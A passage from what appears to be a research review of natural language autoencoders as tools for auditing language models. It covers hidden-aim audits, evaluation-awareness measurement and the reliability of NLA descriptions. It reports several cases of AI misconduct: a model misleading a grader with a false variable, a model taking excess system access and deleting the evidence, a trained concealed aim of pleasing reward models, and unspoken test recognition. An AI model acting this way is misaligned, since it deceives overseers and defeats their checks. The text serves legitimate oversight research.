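### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

The case studies cover a few conversations that the researchers chose. For a broader comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether a sparse autoencoder's features supported the statements in NLA descriptions, and generally found strong agreement.

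A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, so the agreement is evidence that the two methods pick up some of the same content. It is weak evidence for specific statements, because the features tend to stand for broad concepts. A feature for Korean history would also support a description that names the wrong king. In the same tests, the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate.

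### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training.

The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to ones that could do damage, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why it did so.

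The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it different combinations of four tools: conversation with the target, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder for inspecting the target's internal states, and a search of the training data. At the end of an investigation, the auditor wrote a report on the behaviours it had found and their underlying cause.

A report counted as a win if it established that the target had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. Finding a biased behavior, such as putting chocolate into an omelette, wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports by a fixed rubric, which two of the researchers had adjusted until the model's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. They had adapted the rubric from an earlier study and added a clause that gives credit for evidence from the target's internal states. The clause seems fair, since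 an auditor without training data could hardly win otherwise, but it helps the tools that provide such evidence.

According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

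The advantage depended on what other tools the auditor had. NLAs also raised the win rate for auditors who could search all the training data. They made no difference for auditors who could search only the first-stage data, because those auditors usually found the fictional paper almost at once. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea that connected them. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found.

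The researchers know what the target model learned, so they have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the NLA. But that answer is about the model as a whole and doesn't show what any particular activation contained when the model added the chocolate.

The verbalizer could also have learned about the biases before it saw any activations, like the verbalizers that had learned Li and colleagues' made-up facts. The researchers trained the NLA only on generic text, but they started it from a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. A direct control would be to run this verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

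One result suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Those trained just before the midpoint mentioned the general idea and sometimes named the Oxford study. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for the general idea at the earlier layer but not at later ones. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

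The verbalizer started as the model under investigation, so the source of the knowledge may not matter to someone who only wants to uncover the model's aim. It does matter to anyone who reads a description as evidence of what the model was representing during a particular reply.

Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA descriptions with the text directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They gave it either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen3-8B used for predicting text but couldn't report when asked.

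Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate. So the descriptions revealed more than the model could report about the text, but a stronger reader did not need them. This is encouraging for audits of the strongest models, which have no stronger reader, but those models may also have less knowledge of this kind that they can't report. On Bazzani and Mossing's tests, an NLA could have added less to Opus 4.8's answers than to the weaker model's.

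The NLAs did less well on a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing ran a version of the hint test on Qwen3-8B, using a mark next to a wrong option as the hint. A judge tried to tell from the NLA descriptions whether the mark had influenced a given answer. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method clearly raised it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

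### Use in system cards

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among its practical tools for investigating the model. The NLA studies of the language switching and the rigged tool began in the same round of tests.

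In one case from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable to indicate that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions presented this variable as a trick to mislead the task's grader. In another case, described by Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of the model exploited a flaw to gain more access to a system than it should have had, then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing say that auditors now commonly use NLAs before a model's release, and that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 they found further cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

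In the first two cases, the misconduct is visible without an NLA. Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false, and the deleted evidence is part of the record. The NLA adds a motive, which is harder to verify, though a suspicious reader of the transcript might also have guessed it. The cases from Opus 4.8 are potentially more informative because the grader appears nowhere in the text, but for the same reason readers can't use the text to confirm them. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and corroborating findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

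Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Announcements*). According to their system card, cited by Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers this a reason to develop, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly, since the written reasoning may reveal less and less.

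NLAs are slow because they write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over several neighbouring tokens so that one description could cover them all. This made a secret word harder to find, because the model represented it mainly at the start of its reply, but it made invented facts easier to detect as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. An auditor therefore has to choose how much text each description should cover before knowing what the text contains.

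## Whether a good reconstruction shows that a description is true

Each finding in the Opus 4.6 case studies needed support from a second method, such as a search of the training data or an attribution graph. Every description already comes with a reconstruction score. If a good score guaranteed that a description was true, auditors could keep only those with good scores, without measuring the state separately.

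A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, because the reconstructor receives only the text, but the description can still be false. If a thermometer always reads ten degrees too high, every reading is wrong, yet anyone who knows about the error can work out the exact temperature. Similarly, a reconstructor trained alongside a verbalizer can learn the verbalizer's errors and correct for them.

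### True and false claims about the text

The easiest claims to check are those about the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare each one with the text, though Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim. About 64% of claims about a text's theme (for example, that it concerned records of Korea's Joseon dynasty) were true, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still on topic. One description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text never names.

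During training, the reconstruction improved greatly while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. If true claims scored much higher than false ones, that rate should have fallen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the rate didn't rise either, so reinforcement learning probably isn't why NLAs confabulate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than when they deleted a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The score therefore contains some information about truth, but the differences were noisy in individual texts, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

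Repetition across tokens is another guide to whether a claim is true, and it doesn't involve the reconstructor. When the NLA was run on the last ten tokens of a text, claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. This has the same limit as agreement among an oracle's answers, since a verbalizer that tends to make a particular false claim can repeat it at every token.

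An NLA can reconstruct well even when almost everything it writes is false. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries for one NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B and was told to make every statement false but related to the text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that had started from ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 checked both NLAs' claims against the text and rated 0.7% of the first NLA's claims true and 7.6% of the second's. The second NLA's figure was 21% before reinforcement learning, so training made the descriptions less accurate in this small model, unlike in the Claude models.

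A few true words may account for most of a reconstruction's accuracy. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the passage about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the other passages. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as a person can learn to correct for a faulty thermometer.

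Training removes text that carries no information. When Claude ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstruction. But a false detail that changes with the activation can help the reconstruction, so training may keep it.

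### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim also makes the description shorter, which could harm the reconstruction whatever the claim was. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a cleaner test that replaces one claim with a contrary one and leaves the rest of the description alone. If z is the original description and z′ the altered one, the effect of the change is

Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

Here r is a reconstruction score based on the cosine between the rebuilt activation and the real one. It is 0 for the average mismatched pair and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If Δ is above a chosen threshold, the claim is reconstruction-dependent, meaning that the reconstruction gets worse when the claim changes. (The paper calls such claims "grounded", but they may depend on habits that the verbalizer and reconstructor share, and not on the state they describe.)

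Flipping a claim doesn't show whether the original was true, so the paper checks that separately. Whether a claim is true or false, the reconstruction may or may not depend on it.

The test covered a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. Its descriptions scored 0.84, which is high. The reconstructor scored only 0.27 when it received the original text in place of the description, so the descriptions evidently do more than repeat the input. (Part of the gap arises because the reconstructor has specialised in reading descriptions.)

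But of 1,517 specific claims in these high-scoring descriptions, only about 2% were reconstruction-dependent at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Reversing almost any one of these claims would therefore have little effect on the score.

The reconstructor relied on the description's general meaning. The score was still 0.75 after a paraphrase and 0.72 when function words such as "the" were masked, but it fell to 0.04 when content words were masked instead.

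The real share of reconstruction-dependent claims is probably higher than 2%, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control where the activations were known to encode a topic, the score recovered it in only 28% of cases. If the flips missed dependent claims equally often, the real share would be about 7.5% (2.1% ÷ 0.28). This is a rough guide at best, since the control appended text and reranked the results instead of flipping claims. Invalid edits, however, can make the share look too high. When one model wrote the altered claims, about a third of its edits were invalid, mostly because it rewrote too much, and this made the claims look roughly seven times as reconstruction-dependent. The 2% comes from a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

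Most of the details that the NLA got wrong seem to be missing from the activations. After a correction for guessing, a probe at a single token recovered about 6% of specific facts, compared with 18% for the gist. Results were slightly better at later layers. For 316 false claims, the model's own output layer ranked the correct word among its top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer that the NLA reads, and in 10.1% near the end of the network. So the verbalizer often names a person or a date when the activation contains little information about which one is correct. A better description would leave the detail out, but training barely penalizes the verbalizer for inventing one.

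### Private codes

Most false details in the public NLA made no difference to the reconstruction. A false claim that improves the reconstruction would be more troubling, because training would reward it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses invented stories, whose contents are known exactly, to look for such claims.

Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activations come from small networks trained on 120,000 such stories. They come from a point after the first three slots but before the last two, so the network does not yet have access to the activity or the ending.

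In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror and predicted that she would paint and find a shell, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | forest | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | No | 0.11 |
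| paint | juggle | No | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly on the one true word. "Paint" had the largest effect, although it described something that hadn't happened yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which false words carried information about the activation to the reconstructor. "Market", for example, might have stood for a forest. Nobody designed the code or rewarded it directly, but similar codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

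An independent reconstructor revealed them because it had trained without seeing the verbalizer's output and so could not have learned the code. When it replaced the original reconstructor, the share of reconstruction-dependent claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained reconstruction-dependent, so the drop did not occur simply because the new reconstructor was worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different wording and slot order, gave nearly the same results.

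The verbalizer also failed to report facts that it could have reported, and these failures did not show up in the reconstruction score. In a second group of stories, set in a marketplace, some slots could be read from the activations with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

These results come from tiny networks with a tiny vocabulary. Mia's story had only 12 possible places, and a shared code for 12 places is easier to learn than one for all of English. For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the slight damage from paraphrasing and translation didn't grow during training.

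But paraphrasing would detect only some codes, such as those that rely on odd word choices or the order of the passages. It might well miss the code in Mia's story, because a French translation would still place her at a market, and the reconstructor might interpret "marché" the same way. To detect that kind of code, we need to know whether the claim is true or use a reconstructor that was trained separately.

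Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that reconstruction became substantially worse when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory claims. This result is harder to interpret, and they don't count it as clear evidence of a code, because the rewrite removes information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the reconstructor may have been using false claims.

### The right activation with the wrong claim

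Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which is finding the activation that a description belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. The two are easy to confuse when interpreting a reconstruction score. NLA training compares each rebuilt activation only with its own original, so it never requires a description to rule out a false account.

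Denamganaï tested both abilities on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into an activation, and the candidate whose activation is closest to the real one is selected. This favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader of the description never sees.

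For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's description was compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with copies of itself in which another language model had changed a single claim, it won 60.2% of the comparisons, where chance is 50%.

The second result is less certain than the first. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have been guessing. Many of the intended rivals didn't really change the meaning, and only 35 conversations had rivals that a judge confirmed as different. Six kinds of mechanical word swap that weren't meant to falsify anything all gave results close to 50%, which is some evidence of a weak preference for the original claims. Rivals with two or four changed claims weren't clearly easier to reject.

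In one conversation, the description correctly stated that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the rival description replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Rivals like this, with one claim made false, increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases, which were meant to keep every claim, increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

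The effect of a false claim is so small because the reconstruction already contains a much larger error. The rebuilt activation points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token turns it by a further 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error e would be given by

cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

This makes e about 22.06 degrees. A small change in the text therefore hardly affects the error, whether the change makes the description more or less accurate.

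However, the test may make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but many specific claims in NLA descriptions aren't. If the original claim and its rival are both false, the reconstructor has no true claim to choose. Suppose that only a quarter of the original claims were true, which is roughly the rate *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports for web text. If the reconstructor chose at random whenever both claims were false, it could reach 60.2% overall by choosing correctly in 91% of the other cases (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.91 ≈ 0.60). This is an extreme assumption, and claims as basic as "trademark" may be true more often. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the test using only original claims confirmed against the conversation.

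Denamganaï found no private code in this NLA. Another language model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description from another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About one rewrite in twenty seriously damaged the reconstruction for no reason a reader could see. Like the paraphrase tests on Claude, this test could miss a code made of false claims in ordinary English.

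These results all come from one NLA, read at one token position per conversation, and they cover only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. True and false claims about what the model was planning might be easier or harder to tell apart.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction tests sufficiency, meaning whether the text contains enough to recover the activation. A text can meet this standard without correctly describing what the activation does, so they argue that better training or larger samples won't remove the problem.

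A description might have two parts: that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An intervention could distinguish these accounts, because they predict different behaviour when the state changes.

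This argument seems to me decisive in principle for claims about what the model does with an activation, and a simple case shows why.

Two models could have identical first 20 layers but different later layers, so that the same activation leads one to soften bad news and the other to estimate the reader's social class. If the same reconstructor is used for both, and it has none of the later layers, a description of that activation gets the same score for both models, even though it may be true of only one.

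A false claim about what an activation contains could lower the reconstruction score. For example, if a model's activations change when it suspects it is being tested, a description that gets the suspicion wrong could lead the reconstructor to produce a different activation. How much the score falls depends on how large the change is and on whether the reconstructor has learned to respond to it.

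In the steering experiment with the reward for even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's answers, which suggests that such words can matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the score depends on where a word moves the activation, whether or not the word is true. They add that researchers learned what the activation did by steering the model and observing its output.

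They also find support in the deletion experiment. They argue that if the score measured truth, it should treat all false claims alike. But related false claims helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score measured closeness to the right topic. On this reading, true claims help most because they tend to be closest to the topic. However, the deleted claims were all about the input text, as were the claims in the flipping test and in Denamganaï's rivals. The experiments therefore fit the argument but don't test the claims it is mainly about, those about what the model is doing.

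A high reconstruction score is therefore good evidence that a description belongs to its activation, and fair evidence that it has the theme right. It is very weak evidence that a particular name, number or motive in the description is correct, so an auditor still needs a separate measurement to check those details.

### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth enough, researchers can add a reward for true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, then for another 50 steps with an additional reward from a language model. This reward went up for verifiably true claims and down for verifiably false ones. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities didn't clearly suffer.

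When Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are rarely false, so they easily avoid the penalty. The researchers therefore used the reward only briefly at the end of training.

Even the brief version made the NLAs less likely to mention a concept that the experimenters had injected into the model's activations. This may be because an injected concept appears nowhere in the text, so a judge that compares descriptions with the text would not reward mentioning it and might penalise doing so. The reward could then teach the verbalizer to write what the text supports, even when the activation contains something else. An auditor who already has the text would then lose the most useful part of the description.

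Other attempts have helped less. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for reconstruction-dependent claims. Both raised the score used in training, but the share of specific claims that were reconstruction-dependent stayed between 2% and 2.5%. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Generating five descriptions and having a judge choose the most accurate lowered the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%. The paper favors training the target model itself, so that a probe can read chosen facts from its activations. Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to distinguish true accounts from similar alternatives, but has not yet tried it.

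More training of the usual kind does not solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, just as they did on the maths problems. They suspect that details that help the reconstruction crowd out details that would help an auditor. But secret words and injected concepts became easier to find for most of the training. An auditor who chooses the version of an NLA with the best reconstruction may therefore get one that is worse for their question, and can find this out only by testing it on similar questions with known answers.

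## Testing descriptions of beliefs and reasoning steps that cannot be observed

We have no questions with known answers for checking the claim that a model believes it is being tested. The belief matters because a safety test is weak evidence if the model behaves well only when it recognises the test. Developers mostly count how often a model says it suspects a test, but this count can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

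### Fifty tokens per transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken suspicion in NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer, Kyle, after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, the model declined and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

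To measure this more generally, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They obtained a description of the activation at each token and had a language model grade whether it referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one of its 50 descriptions. The grader's main difficulty was distinguishing references to a test from statements that only described the kind of task. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with 97% of their labels.

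That agreement is only partly reassuring, because the grader judges 50 descriptions per transcript and could make a mistake on any of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of transcripts with nothing to flag. Real coding sessions are a better check. The grader flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts from inside Anthropic, which implies an error rate of about 0.1% per description or less on that kind of text. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected that topic.

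### Changing what the model should believe

Nobody can observe the belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly.

They first compared tests with real use, taking the 4% rate for the coding sessions as an approximate noise floor. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these ten the model never said that it suspected a test. The rate of stated suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. However, two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just over 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly different from the rate in ordinary use.

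They then steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Adding this direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations, even on MMLU and GPQA, where the model never mentioned a test.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

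The blackmail test is an exception, because the measure was lower than the rate of stated suspicion. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. The descriptions therefore missed a suspicion for which there was some outside evidence, since it was stated in the response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, and sampling more tokens would raise the rate. They also considered asking the model afterwards, but a model that rereads the whole conversation may work out something it hadn't noticed at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it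 receives only one activation.

### The look of a test

Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that some state differs between tests and real use. The state might represent how artificial the prompt is or whether it is formatted like a benchmark. Such a state would respond to all three manipulations the same way a belief would.

Some of the descriptions that the grader counted as showing awareness fit this reading well. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", and another referred to the task format of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Recognising a benchmark's format does not require believing that the answers will be graded.

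The objection is strongest against the comparison with real use and against the rewritten prompts. The rewritten chemistry question differs from the original in format, tone, story and how likely it is to be a test. Steering is somewhat harder to explain away, because the direction came from a statement about testing, not a change of format. When subtracting that direction lowers the measure, the descriptions presumably depended on something that overlaps with the idea of a test. But a model may well represent "this looks like a benchmark" and "someone is testing me" in overlapping directions.

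To separate the two readings, we need prompts where they make different predictions:

| | The model believes it is a test | The model believes it is real use |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks artificial | Both readings predict a high rate | Only the artificiality reading predicts a high rate |
| The prompt looks natural | Only the belief reading predicts a high rate | Both readings predict a low rate |

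Researchers could vary the belief by training two copies of a model differently and giving them the same prompts, as in the hidden-word experiments. This would be better than changing the belief with a sentence in the prompt, which a verbalizer could simply repeat. One copy would learn that requests mentioning a certain company are always tests, and the other that the company is an ordinary customer. If the descriptions mentioned a test only for the first copy, the prompt couldn't explain the difference. The verbalizer would have to start from a model that had learned neither belief, so that it couldn't supply the answer itself. Donnelly and colleagues describe a model like the first copy, trained earlier by Hua and colleagues, that treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test.

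### A model that marks what it takes for a test

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. Donnelly and colleagues made one from Qwen3.5-27B by training it on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being tested. The model learned to print the sign, but it also reasoned at length about tests, so they trained it further to drop this reasoning and keep the sign. The sign gives researchers a label for each answer, even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test.

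This training taught the model to print the sign, but the model still had to distinguish tests from other prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers in which it printed the sign when the system prompt identified it only as an X100 model, and when the prompt also included a statement about the situation. MMLU consists of exam questions, HarmBench of harmful requests, and WildChat of real conversations with a chatbot.

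| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The sign doesn't depend on format alone, since it almost disappears from exam questions when the model is told that they are not an evaluation. But telling the model that it is in deployment hardly changes its response to the same questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still face a test. Alternatively, the sign may partly depend on the word "evaluation".

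Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original Qwen had remarked that something looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where Qwen had remarked that someone might be testing its behaviour (−0.09). The later training may have contributed to this, because it rewarded the sign on benchmark questions and penalised it on WildChat.

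So the organism supplies only part of the experiment. It leaves some exam questions unmarked and marks some ordinary requests as tests, but a sentence in the prompt determines which it does, and a verbalizer could base its description on that sentence. Donnelly and colleagues also didn't test an NLA.

They tested three other methods, all built on the original Qwen so that none could have learned what the sign meant. Each was used to predict the sign from earlier activations. Just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The best activation oracle setting reached 0.632, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, reached 0.717. These scores overstate the methods' accuracy because they are the best of many variants, and on one of the four sets all three methods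 were close to chance. However, the model may not yet have classified the prompt as a test or not, and its extra training may have made its activations harder for these methods to read.

One result weakens the steering evidence for NLAs. A direction from Hua and colleagues' work was the most effective at controlling the sign. Steering the model along it towards "evaluation" raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But when used as a probe at the same point before the reasoning, this direction had a median AUC of 0.485, no better than chance. A direction can therefore change how often a behaviour occurs without predicting when it will occur naturally. Likewise, an NLA that responds to steering may miss suspicion that arises without it.

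### Whether the influence changed the answer

Even if a description is correct that a model suspects it is being tested, an overseer will want to know whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior. Researchers can't cleanly remove a suspicion and rerun the model, but they can remove a hint from the prompt and rerun it, as in the experiments on stated reasoning, then check whether the descriptions revealed the hint's effect.

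Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions in a row. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen chose the marked wrong option, they removed the square from the last question and asked again. If Qwen now answered correctly, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer, the square had not caused the mistake. They kept only items where at least four of five repeated answers agreed, and ended up with 438 of each kind, matched for difficulty.

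In both kinds of case, a reader sees a marked wrong option and a model that chose it, so the text does little to distinguish them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test whether descriptions say that the square marks right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing instead tested descriptions on something that happened only when they ran the model again. Their improved NLAs did not do clearly better on this test, perhaps because activations hold little information of this kind.

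Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found evidence that NLA descriptions contain some of this information. He asked a Qwen and a Gemma model 200 opinion survey questions, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the option the pressure favoured. He then trained a simple classifier to recover three facts from the words of the descriptions. The scores are again areas under the ROC curve.

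| What the classifier had to recover | Score |
|---|---|
| Which option the pressure favoured | 0.81–0.92 |
| Which option the model chose | at least 0.98 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The descriptions therefore mostly contained what anyone could read in the prompt and the answer. In one of these experiments, a probe on the same activations scored 0.765 at predicting whether the answer had changed, while the descriptions scored 0.577. The verbalizer's input evidently contained relevant information that its descriptions omitted. However, the probe may have detected indecision rather than influence. If the model was undecided about a question, almost any influence could have changed its answer, so a probe that detected indecision would score well.

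For a related data set, Sood also added to each description a sentence that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. The reconstructor did no better with this sentence than with one stating the opposite. NLA training would therefore not have rewarded the verbalizer for reporting the influence.

He tried using a language model as a judge, and tested it by planting a unique word in every description of a swayed answer and in no other description. The judge could have scored perfectly by noticing the word, but it missed it. In other studies that use such a judge, a description may therefore contain signs of influence even when the judge finds none.

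### Predicting what an edit will do

Hints are artificial, and an explanation of ordinary behaviour should help us predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour they hadn't planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations. An investigating model picked out unexpected responses, tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt behind each one, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

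In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The target models were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B.

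None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools did influence the predictors, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

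This is consistent with the successes with hidden words and hidden aims, where an auditor can look for anything in the description that is missing from the prompt. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know which of many visible features had mattered. A better tool might still fail this test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. The predictors also weren't allowed to steer the model, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

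Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the NLA had contributed to four published case studies, including the replies in Russian, the rigged tool and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus without giving the cause, and it could guess the cause every time. This makes the Russian case less impressive as a discovery. However, Opus was given a clear description of the problem, and the published explanation may have influenced how the researchers wrote that description.

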